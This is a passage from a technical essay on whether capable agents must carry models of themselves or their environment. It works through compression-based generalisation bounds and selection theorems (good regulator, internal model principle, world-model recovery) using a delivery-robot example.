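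The best current results come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They use PAC-Bayes bounds, which allow for errors on the training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For independent examples, one such bound limits the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss in training:

$$R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{train}} \le \Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2^{L}}{\delta}}.$$

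Here $R_{\text{new}}$ is the model's expected loss on new data, $R_{\text{train}}$ is its average loss on the $n$ training examples, $\Delta$ is the largest possible loss, and $L$ is the length in bits of a code for the model. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), the largest possible gap between $R_{\text{new}}$ and $R_{\text{train}}$ is about 0.53 at 16 bits per parameter, 0.26 at 4 bits and 0.13 at 1 bit. These figures assume for simplicity that the tokens are independent and $\Delta = 1$. Qiu and colleagues use a related bound for real text, in which each token depends on the ones before.

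Their method encodes the training process instead of the parameters. A student model generates candidate training samples, and a teacher model picks the ones the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting point and the same random numbers can regenerate the candidates, so the code records only the teacher's choices. These choices take few bits when teacher and student nearly agree. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds beat those from compressing every parameter to 4 bits, even assuming that compression does no damage to the model. Finzi and colleagues set the previous record in 2025 with 4-bit compression.

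Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to its description length. The bound also predicted overfitting when a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, and gave its best guarantee after about one pass.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to models rewarded for answers a program can check. Because the starting model is fixed, the bound needs to count only the bits in the change to its parameters, which it weights with Solomonoff's prior.

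These results support the general link between compression and generalisation. But they measure the total length of a model's code, so they can't show whether any of it describes the model itself.

### A fact that 1,000 rules share

Suppose the robot has 1,000 rules for different routes, and the right decision in each depends on how much energy the robot uses per kilometre. Eight bits can distinguish 256 levels of consumption. If each rule has its own copy of the number, the copies take 8,000 bits. The robot could instead store the number once and put a 2-bit pointer to it in each rule, for a total of $8 + 2 \times 1{,}000 = 2{,}008$ bits. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the Occam bound falls from about 111,000 examples to about 28,000. Under Solomonoff's prior, the shorter program has $2^{5992}$ times the weight of the longer one.

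The rest of each rule takes the same space with or without sharing. If it needs 20 bits per rule, the totals are 28,000 bits without sharing and 22,008 with it, and the bound falls from about 388,000 examples to about 305,000. Sharing still saves 83,000 examples, but the saving is 21 per cent of the total instead of 75 per cent.

The gap is much larger if the robot changes after it has learned its rules. Suppose its wheel bearing wears out and its consumption rises to a new steady level. With a shared number, the robot can keep all its rules and pointers and has only 8 bits to relearn. The bound is then

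$$\frac{1}{0.05}(8 \ln 2 + \ln 100) \approx 203$$

examples, compared with 111,000 if it has to relearn 1,000 copies separately. This is the best case for a self-model, because an agent's body and abilities often change while the rest of its task stays the same.

The same calculation works for any fact that many rules share, such as the width of the streets or the strength of gravity. It supports a self-model in particular only if facts about the agent matter in unusually many of its tasks, which is plausible because the agent takes part in all of them. The shared number also meets the demanding standard for a self-model, because changing it changes the robot's decisions on every route where consumption matters. The robot doesn't need a label that marks the number as a fact about itself.

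### When the saving disappears

Sharing has a fixed cost. Let $n$ rules use a fact of $k$ bits, let each pointer take $p$ bits, and let the code that looks up and applies the shared fact take $s$ bits. Sharing is shorter only if

$$n(k-p) > k + s.$$

If the lookup code takes no bits, sharing saves space in the robot's case once there are two rules. If the code takes 600 bits, sharing saves space only with 102 or more rules, so an agent with a handful of rules about its battery would do better to store the numbers separately.

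The saving also shrinks if the fact differs from task to task. The robot might use different amounts of energy on hills, on ice and with a trailer. Each pointer must then specify which value to use, which takes more bits as the number of values grows.

| How the robot stores its consumption | Bits | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One shared value | 2,008 | about 27,900 |
| 4 shared values | 2,032 | about 28,300 |
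| 16 shared values | 4,128 | about 57,300 |
| 64 shared values | 6,512 | about 90,400 |
| 128 shared values | 8,024 | about 111,300 |
| A separate copy in every rule | 8,000 | about 111,000 |

With 128 values, the pointers take up more space than the sharing saves. The robot could still save space if it found a formula that predicted consumption from slope, temperature and load, but such a formula may not exist for every ability.

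*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two views of general ability. On one view, a few general methods work across most real problems. On the other, a capable system combines many narrow skills, and getting better at one does little for the rest. The essay supports the narrow view with cases of people who lose the ability to recognise faces but can still recognise objects. For the general view, it cites evidence that the visual cortex of people born blind can take over tasks such as reading braille. If abilities are mostly separate, an agent can't use a single fact about itself to predict how well it will do at a given task, so a model of its abilities becomes a long list.

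Even when sharing a fact shortens the code, the saving may be too small to matter. A language model with a billion-bit code would save 5,992 bits by sharing the fact in the example, or about six millionths of the total. A bound that depends on the total length would hardly change. Compression would strongly favour sharing in such a model only if facts about the model affected a large part of what it has to predict.

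### Examples that suffice and examples that an agent needs

The Occam bound gives a number of examples that is sufficient, but fewer might also be enough. It therefore doesn't follow that an agent with 1,000 separate copies of a fact needs 111,000 examples, or that it learns more slowly than an agent with one shared copy.

Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, report a bound in the other direction. In the worst case, a learner needs more than

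$$\max\left(\frac{d-1}{32\varepsilon},\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the available hypotheses can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. It depends on what the hypotheses can do, not on how long they are. With 8,000 bits, $d$ can't exceed 8,000, so this bound never requires more than about 5,000 examples in the robot's case. If $d$ is only 100, it requires 92. The robot with separate copies might therefore learn from far fewer than the 28,000 examples that are enough for the robot with the shared fact.

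How one describes a hypothesis also affects the bound. If all 1,000 copies agree, the short program "repeat this value 1,000 times" can describe them. Li, Tromp and Vitányi use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, instead of the hypothesis's written length. In one of their examples, a learner reconstructs a DNA sequence of three billion letters from fragments of 500 letters. This change reduces the number of examples in the bound by a factor of about seven, although the learning method stays the same.

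A shallow system whose copies happen to agree can therefore have as good a guarantee as a system with a shared self-model. Sharing ensures that the copies agree, but they might also agree because the learner got each one right separately.

### Short programs can be slow

Description length ignores running time. The robot could have a compact program that simulates its battery street by street for every possible route, but if the program takes two seconds to run and the robot has a tenth of a second to decide, it is too slow to help the robot choose. The robot would do better to store the answers for its usual routes.

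In the method Qiu and colleagues developed, a shorter code can take far more computation. To send a choice worth 40 bits of information, the encoder needs about $2^{40}$ candidates (roughly a trillion), and the code takes at most about 56 bits. Splitting the choice into four parts of 10 bits each reduces the work to about 4,100 candidates in total but raises the limit on the code to about 89 bits. Qiu and colleagues also attribute part of the extra compressibility of larger models to the extra computation those models use.

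Leonid Levin proposed measuring a program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The logarithm gives time little weight, so a program that is 20 bits shorter can take a million times as long and still score about the same. This suits a search with no deadline much better than it suits a robot that must quickly choose a turn at a junction.

The robot could store its answers in a table and still keep a self-model to calculate them. At two seconds per route, it could recalculate 1,000 answers in about 33 minutes while charging, then use the table as it drove. It would need to recalculate them only when something about it changed. Time pressure therefore favours using a table during the trip, and the case for also keeping a self-model depends on how often the table goes out of date.

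### Training does not count bits

Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent rather than by searching for the shortest program. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The number of parameters is fixed from the start, so training does not directly penalise a network with spare capacity for storing the same fact 1,000 times.

There is still good evidence that networks favour simple functions. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite work by Mingard and colleagues on functions that turn a string of bits into a yes or a no. The networks learned simple functions well and did poorly on most complex ones. They were exponentially more likely to learn simpler functions, but did not always learn the simplest one.

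This preference concerns which function a network computes, and the robot's two designs compute the same function. A preference for simple functions would make the 1,000 rules more likely to agree about the robot's consumption, but they could agree by sharing one number or by each having its own copy. Gradient descent might still favour the shared number, because examples from every route would help to correct it, while each separate copy would be corrected only by examples from its own route. It would take experiments to find out whether this happens in a given network.

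### A general model may be cheaper

An agent may also get most of what it needs to know about itself from a model it has for other purposes. A language model must predict text by and about many kinds of people and AI systems. If it already has a general model of how AI systems behave, it could apply that model to itself using almost no extra capacity.

Suppose an agent needs 1,000 facts about itself, each of 8 bits. A model built from scratch would take 8,000 bits. If the general model gets 990 of the facts right, the agent has to store only the ten exceptions. Each exception takes 10 bits to identify the fact and 8 bits to give the right value, for a total of 180 bits.

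Compression then favours a general model with a short list of corrections. This still counts as a self-model, because the agent uses it to predict its own behaviour, but very little of it is specific to the agent. The agent also needs to know that the general model applies to it, which is self-locating knowledge. A small correction can still greatly affect performance, as it would for the fleet robot with the faulty cell.

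### Weakness instead of length

In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) rejects the link between compression and generalisation and argues that a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still fitting the examples.

Bennett starts from a finite vocabulary of yes-or-no conditions. A statement is a set of conditions that can all hold at once. Its description length is the number of conditions it contains, and its weakness is the number of statements that include all of those conditions. In one of Bennett's examples, both $\{z\}$ and $\{j,k\}$ fit the data. The shorter, $\{z\}$, is compatible with two of the six listed possibilities, while $\{j,k\}$ is compatible with four. Bennett's rule favours the weaker hypothesis, so it picks $\{j,k\}$ even though it is longer.

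Bennett proves that the weakest hypothesis has the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. The proof counts a hypothesis as generalising to a task if it permits all the correct decisions, but Bennett's definition of a correct hypothesis also requires it to exclude the wrong ones. This omission makes the proof much less persuasive, because a weaker hypothesis permits more decisions, which makes it more likely to include every right one but less likely to exclude every wrong one. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also doubtful for an agent in a world with regularities.

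Bennett's experiment is separate evidence. It used binary addition and multiplication problems with four bits of input and four of output, which gives 16 correct strings for each operation. A program received some of these strings and found both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A hypothesis succeeded if it recovered all 16 strings when one bit was missing from each.

| Operation and strings seen | Weakest hypothesis succeeds | Shortest hypothesis succeeds |
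|---|---|---|
| Addition, 6 of 16 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition, 10 of 16 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition, 14 of 16 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication, 6 of 16 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication, 10 of 16 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication, 14 of 16 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis did better in every row, although the difference for addition with six strings is well within the margin of error. However, the problems are tiny, and the number of conditions in a logical formula is a crude substitute for the length of the shortest program. The results show that one measure of length can be a poor guide, but not that compression in general is.

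In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett (2026) renames weakness "freedom" and tests it on neural networks that generate outputs. In 29 of 30 cases, choosing among trained networks by freedom gave better results than choosing by performance on validation data. The freedom method also had access to unlabelled inputs from the wider task, which may account for some of its advantage.

If Bennett is right, the shared-fact argument is unconvincing, because a shorter description is no reason to expect better decisions on new routes. Freedom depends on which behaviour a system permits, not on how it is built, so a robot with one shared number has the same freedom as a robot with 1,000 matching copies. The shared number would still make it easier to adapt to a worn bearing.

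## Theorems showing that competent agents carry a model of their environment

Limits on size and data prevent a capable agent from storing everything separately, but they don't determine what it has to store instead. Selection theorems address this question by starting from the agent's performance. The main results so far concern models of the environment, so they apply to the agent itself only where the agent is part of what it has to predict.

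### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. The paper's theorem is much weaker than the claim in its title.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible. A regulator that sees the state of the system could choose its response at random, but this never lowers the entropy below what the best fixed responses achieve. So the simplest of the best regulators makes one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

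Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it doesn't establish that every good regulator is a model. Richens and colleagues make the more damaging objection that the mapping can assign the same response to every state. If the delivery robot always ends up fully charged after eight hours at its dock, "stay for eight hours" is a best response to every battery level. A robot that always does this satisfies the theorem without distinguishing a full battery from an empty one. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a robot that never charges and is always flat by noon has a steady outcome. Li and colleagues add that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

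Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that needs almost no assumptions. An agent and an environment affect each other, and some of their combined states form a "good set", such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combined states that the system never leaves once it enters. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives input.

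The belief may be trivial, however. A heater with only one internal state always "believes" only that the temperature is somewhere in the permitted range. Virgo and colleagues also say that the observer attributes the model to the system, so it isn't a property of the system alone. Their result holds for an organism that regulates its own body temperature, but even then the model is of the organism's environment.

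Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose a controller has to hold the robot at a steady speed on a long hill. If it adds power only in proportion to the current shortfall in speed, it can't fully cancel the effect of the slope, because the extra power would disappear along with the shortfall. A controller that adds up the shortfall over time can, because the running total, and the extra power based on it, remain when the shortfall reaches zero. This running total, called an integrator, is a small model of a constant disturbance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the general rule that a controller can achieve perfect regulation for a class of signals only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them, such as an oscillator for a regular wave. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems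 with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) proves that a controller that keeps the whole system stable achieves perfect regulation if and only if it contains such a copy. The copy models only the disturbance, although engineers also use knowledge of the robot's motor to keep the system stable. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) notes that one version of the principle relies on a strong assumption that many control strategies violate. In that version, the "model" is a mapping between two systems as a theorist describes them, and it may not correspond to any mechanism inside the controller.

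### Goals that reveal what an agent must know

Richens and colleagues require an agent to achieve many different goals, which is much more than keeping an outcome steady. They show that one can then infer the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ from the agent's choices.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the current state in full, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes permanent breakdowns, so the theorem doesn't apply if the delivery robot's battery could die in the street with nobody coming to fetch it.

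The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of these that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth $n$ is the number of items on the list. Composite goals join several lists with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal-conditioned agent's policy takes the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues assume that this policy is deterministic and that the agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal up to depth $n$.

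Suppose the delivery robot is at the bottom of an icy ramp. When it drives at the ramp, it reaches the top with probability $P$, and we want to find $P$ only by giving the robot goals and watching its first action. We offer it a choice:

- flash the left light now, then try the ramp 50 times and reach the top at most $k$ times; or
- flash the right light now, then try the ramp 50 times and reach the top more than $k$ times.

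The robot can't affect its chance on any one attempt, so the number of successes $X$ follows a binomial distribution. Its best possible chance of achieving the first option is $\Pr(X \le k)$, and of achieving the second, $\Pr(X > k)$. A perfect robot chooses the right light when $k$ is small and switches to the left light when $k$ reaches the median number of successes, which is within one of $50P$. The value of $k$ at which it switches therefore gives an estimate of $P$.

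An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but $\delta$ limits how far off it can be. Let $N$ be the number of attempts and $k^*$ the smallest $k$ for which the robot flashes its left light. Since it still flashed its right light at $k^*-1$, the chance of at least $k^*$ successes must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the chance of fewer. This gives

$$\Pr(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

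If $k^*$ is $t$ standard deviations above the mean, Chebyshev's one-sided inequality says that this probability is at most $1/(1+t^2)$. Together the two inequalities give $t^2 \le 1/(1-\delta)$, and the same argument works if $k^*$ is below the mean. The standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$, so the estimate $\hat P = k^*/N$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

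Each attempt uses up two items on the list, one for driving at the ramp and one for the result. The light is one more, so $n = 2N+1$. Substituting $N = (n-1)/2$ gives the theorem's bound:

$$|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With 50 attempts the depth is 101. If $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075. The robot's actual choices give a more accurate estimate than the bound guarantees. At $k = 24$ the two options have chances of 0.444 and 0.556. Choosing the worse one would give the robot only 80 per cent of the best achievable chance, and its failure rate requires at least 90 per cent. It therefore has to switch at $k = 25$, which makes the estimate exactly 0.5.

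| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error when $P = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.236 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.224 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.022 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information if it keeps the same failure rate on very long goals. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the robot slips off the ramp once in 100 attempts, then with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the slip probability of 0.01. A good agent may therefore lack information about unlikely transitions, including dangerous ones.

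Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent, whatever its architecture or training, can generalise to long tasks without learning a world model. The proof doesn't require the agent to be competent at every goal, because about $n$ either-or goals are enough to find one transition probability.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound is trivial when $n = 1$, and Richens and colleagues prove that a different method would not fix this. If an agent's goals all concern the state immediately after its first action, it can choose perfectly by knowing only which action is most likely to produce one of the desired states, without knowing how likely that is.

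Suppose an agent is at a junction where every action has the same chance of leading to each next street. Every choice is then optimal, whether the chance of reaching a given street is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. A shallow ranking of actions is therefore enough for this agent, and no procedure can work out the transition probability from its policy.

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published a separate theorem about agents that adapt to changes in the environment rather than to new goals. An agent that copes with a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that this requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, suppose the robot's state includes whether the road is cold and whether it is icy. To pursue any goal in its own town, the robot needs to know only how likely each combination is after each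 action. If the council starts salting the roads, the robot also needs to know that cold causes ice and not the other way round, which it can't determine from the transition probabilities.

### The experiment, and goals the agent fails

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then estimated the transition probabilities from each agent's choices alone.

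| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error at every depth. Longer goals helped up to a point, after which the agents' own inaccuracies probably limited further improvement. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any useful $\delta$, but a low average failure rate was enough for the method to work in practice.

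However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one, but it isn't evidence that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

Complete failure on some goals may be hard to avoid. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the goal and the current state and isn't optimal, it will violate any fixed failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. For $\delta$ below one half, the error is at most

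$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

The first term shrinks faster with $n$ than the earlier bound does, but the second doesn't shrink. The certification procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it checks an agent against a known environment. Lu and colleagues note that an agent can often succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the environment that don't matter for its tasks, so general competence doesn't guarantee an accurate model of any particular thing.

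### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent with a higher failure rate could toss a coin for every either-or goal. It would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about the ramp. For 50 attempts with $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

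Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With 50 attempts there are $2^{50}$ possible orders of success and failure, and the original either-or goals have to list them all. The new goals compare only two sequences, such as "succeed $r$ times in a row" and "fail once". Suppose $P = 0.7$ and the robot always chooses the more likely sequence. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240, while a single failure has a probability of 0.3. The robot therefore chooses the successes when $r = 3$ and the failure when $r = 4$, which shows that $P$ is between 0.68 and 0.72. For a deterministic agent, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$ as the goals get deeper.

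Cifuentes proves that the result still holds under partial observability, even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After its first action the agent can move at random, and it will eventually make all the attempts without knowing it. It needs to know the probability only to choose that first action. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. Cifuentes leaves open how much an agent would have to know in less extreme cases.

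### Average regret and bets

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the failure rate on every goal with an average over many goals. The method treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side of the bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. If the agent chooses the worse side with probability $w$, its regret as a fraction of the best achievable chance is

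$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For example, suppose the better side of a bet wins 90 per cent of the time. An agent that picks the worse side one time in ten wins 82 per cent of the time, and its regret is 0.089. An agent with low regret must therefore choose correctly on clear-cut bets, but it can do almost anything on bets that are close to even.

For a fully observed environment, Nayebi proves that the average error in the estimated probabilities is at most

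$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1n\right), \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $\bar\delta$ is the average regret, $\gamma$ is the margin above which a bet counts as clear-cut, and $t_\gamma = \sqrt{(1+2\gamma)/(1-2\gamma)}$. Since $\gamma$ is below one half, $c(\gamma)$ is below one, so the guarantee is never better than the average regret, however long the goals are.

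That matters in a large environment, because Nayebi averages over every combination of starting state, action and next state, and most combinations may be impossible. The probabilities of all the next states after an action add up to one, so with 1,000 states the average probability is 0.001. A robot that always bets on "at most $k$ successes" is right about every impossible transition, and if it can carry out the attempts, its average regret on long goals is about 0.001 or less. The theorem is still correct, since an estimate of zero for every transition has an average error of 0.001, but a constant policy again meets the standard, as it did for Conant and Ashby.

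Nayebi's theorems for partial observability are more informative because they exclude such policies by requiring that a reasonable share of the bets clearly favour each side. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, such as whether it will see the far bank if it drives over the bridge. Even perfect choices on these bets don't always reveal the probabilities. If the bridge is either open all day or closed all day, a robot should bet on "open" whether the chance that it is open is 60 or 90 per cent. To distinguish these cases, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With ten different lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

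### What an agent has to remember

The no-aliasing theorem shows when an agent has to remember something it can no longer see. Suppose the robot is at a junction where it can't see the bridge. On some days it has passed a sign saying the bridge is closed, and on others a sign saying it is open. Its current observation is the same in both cases, but its chance of getting across is 10 per cent after the first sign and 90 per cent after the second.

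If the robot's memory is in the same state on both kinds of day, it has to bet the same way, perhaps at random. Let $x$ be its probability of betting on a successful crossing. It is wrong with probability $1-x$ when the bridge is open and $x$ when it is closed, which averages one half whatever $x$ is. On a bet with a margin of at least $\gamma$ each way, a wrong choice costs at least $c(\gamma)$. Let $q$ be the probability that a random pair of histories and a random bet produce a conflict like this between histories that the memory doesn't distinguish. Then

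$$\text{average regret} \ge \frac{q\,c(\gamma)}{2}.$$

At the junction $\gamma = 0.4$, so $c(\gamma) \approx 0.889$. If such conflicts come up in 20 per cent of cases, a robot that forgets the sign has an average regret of at least 0.089. Any robot with a lower regret must remember something that distinguishes at least some of these cases. The forgotten fact could also be about the robot itself, such as damage to one of its wheels. The result holds for policies that choose at random and doesn't assume that the robot has an explicit model.

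What an agent must remember depends on its tasks. If none of them involves the bridge, it can forget the sign and perform just as well. Nayebi accepts this and notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose that good policies in two environments pass through the same state but must act differently there. An agent that is close enough to optimal in both must then have a different distribution of memory states at that state in each environment. It is close enough if its loss is less than half the product of three numbers: the chance of reaching the state, the discount factor for rewards received at that point, and the loss from a wrong action there. If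 the agent always reaches the state, the discount factor is 0.9 and a wrong action loses 0.5, the limit is 0.225.

This was tested in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its target is at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In one version of the world the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Nothing in the corridor shows which version the agent is in, so it has to try a control to find out.

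| Agent | Success rate | Error in predicting the next state at the fork, without and with the agent's internal state |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28, 0.28 |
| Last three steps, with actions | 0.88 | 0.47, 0.33 |
| Recurrent memory of states | 0.75 | 0.46, 0.17 |
| Recurrent memory of states and actions | 0.78 | 0.48, 0.28 |
| No memory, but told which version it is in | 1.00 | 0.50, 0.00 |

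An agent that always commits to one arm would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse than that because it often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor until its time ran out. On the first visit to the fork, probes could not identify the version of the world from the internal states of any of the four uninformed agents. After an agent with memory had tried an arm and returned, probes identified the version with 97 to 100 per cent accuracy, while probes of the agent without memory stayed at chance.

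These results fit the theorem well, but they don't show that success depends on a rich model. Among the agents that had to work out the version for themselves, the one that remembered only its last three steps succeeded most often, yet its internal state improved predictions less than either recurrent agent's did. It could succeed with a narrow rule, such as "if the last control moved you the wrong way, use the other one". Training difficulties probably explain much of the recurrent agents' shortfall, since even a recurrent agent that was told the version succeeded only 78 per cent of the time.

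Yamin and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an observer can approximately reconstruct the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory, if that memory is sufficient to predict the values of a set of test goals. These values are themselves predictions about the next state, so the assumption is already close to the conclusion.

### A table can contain a world model

The theorems that recover probabilities from a policy apply no matter how the agent chooses its actions, so they cover a lookup table with the right entries as well as a planner. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

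The icy ramp has 51 either-or goals, one for each $k$ from 0 to 50. A table can store the robot's first actions as 51 bits, with "right light" for the first 25 and "left light" for the other 26. Anyone can recover $P = 0.5$ by finding where the entries change. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a table with 51 bits for each takes 102,000 bits. Storing the 2,000 probabilities directly, to the nearest fiftieth, takes about 12,000 bits.

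Both contain a world model in the theorem's sense, but only the second stores each probability as a number that a planner could use. If the ramp gets icier and $P$ falls to 0.3, ten separate entries in the table become wrong, so by the more demanding standard the table has no model of the ramp.

A table couldn't handle every goal that Richens and colleagues allow. By Cifuentes's count, an environment of this size has on the order of $2^{600}$, or about $10^{180}$, goals that combine just two sequences of depth three. An agent competent at all of them must therefore compress its policy. The natural way is to store the transition probabilities and plan with them, but the theorem doesn't prove that this is the only way. Its proof uses a small set of goals that fits easily in a table, and the argument against tables depends entirely on the size of the full set.

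### The world as its own best model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Richens and colleagues summarise his proposal as saying that the world is its own best model, and that agents can produce all intelligent behaviour by sensing and acting in a continuous loop, without learning explicit representations. They acknowledge that model-free agents that work across many tasks have largely supported this view. Virgo and colleagues also mention many agents from artificial life that perform their tasks with no apparent model.

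The disagreement is partly about what "model" means. Brooks denied that an agent needs explicit representations, while Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy carries certain information about the environment. A robot built the way Brooks recommended could be consistent with both claims if its reflexes encoded the right probabilities.

They still disagree about whether the agent needs the information before it acts. The either-or goals make the robot choose a light before its first attempt at the ramp, so it can't use the world as its model. If the goal allowed 20 practice runs first, a robot that knew nothing about the ramp could count its successes and then usually choose well. It would have to remember something about the practice runs, as the ForkWorld agents did after trying an arm, but it wouldn't need a prior model of the ramp.

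Brooks's approach therefore works best where a robot can easily check its surroundings and undo its mistakes. A robot can drive up to a door to check whether it's open, but it can't safely test whether 400 Wh will get it to a customer and back by making the trip, because it will be stranded if the charge runs out.

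## Does a model of the world have to include the agent?

A short argument extends the theorems about world models to self-models. To predict what happens next, an agent has to predict the consequences of its own actions. An agent that does this well represents what it can bring about, so a good world model necessarily contains a good self-model.

This argument conflates three kinds of prediction. The delivery robot can predict what will happen if it drives onto the bridge, which is the effect of an action. It can predict whether it will drive onto the bridge, which is a choice. It can predict whether it will get a parcel across town, which depends on the effects of many actions and the choices it makes along the way. The theorems cover only the effects of actions.

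### What a transition model leaves out

Both Richens et al. and Nayebi recover the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, which cover some facts about the agent. If the state includes the robot's battery charge and wheel wear, an accurate model has to include how driving changes them. The argument is therefore right about the robot's body, as far as the state describes it.

However, a transition probability can mix facts about the body with facts about the road. Suppose a robot uses 420 Wh on a six-kilometre trip. Its consumption could be high because of a worn bearing, which would raise it on every route, or a steep hill, which affects only this one. The robot can predict the trip's consumption perfectly without knowing the cause.

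Transition probabilities also don't show whether the agent's choice made a difference. Suppose a building has two doors, and the robot has time to try only one on each visit. In the first version, both doors are open on half of the visits and both are locked on the rest. In the second, exactly one door is open each time, chosen at random. Each door opens half the time in both versions, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if the robot has just found the left door open, the right door would also have opened in the first version and would have been locked in the second. Nayebi proves with an example of this form that even perfect knowledge of the effects of actions isn't enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

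The agent's choices are missing altogether, because the action is an input to the model. To predict what will actually happen next, one has to combine the transition probabilities with the agent's policy:

$$\Pr(s' \mid h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,P_{ss'}(a),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $s$ the current state. The theorems give estimates of $P$ and say nothing about whether the agent can predict $\pi$. In Nayebi's version for partial observability, the agent only places a bet, and the environment then carries out a fixed series of actions. The agent never has to predict whether it would choose those actions.

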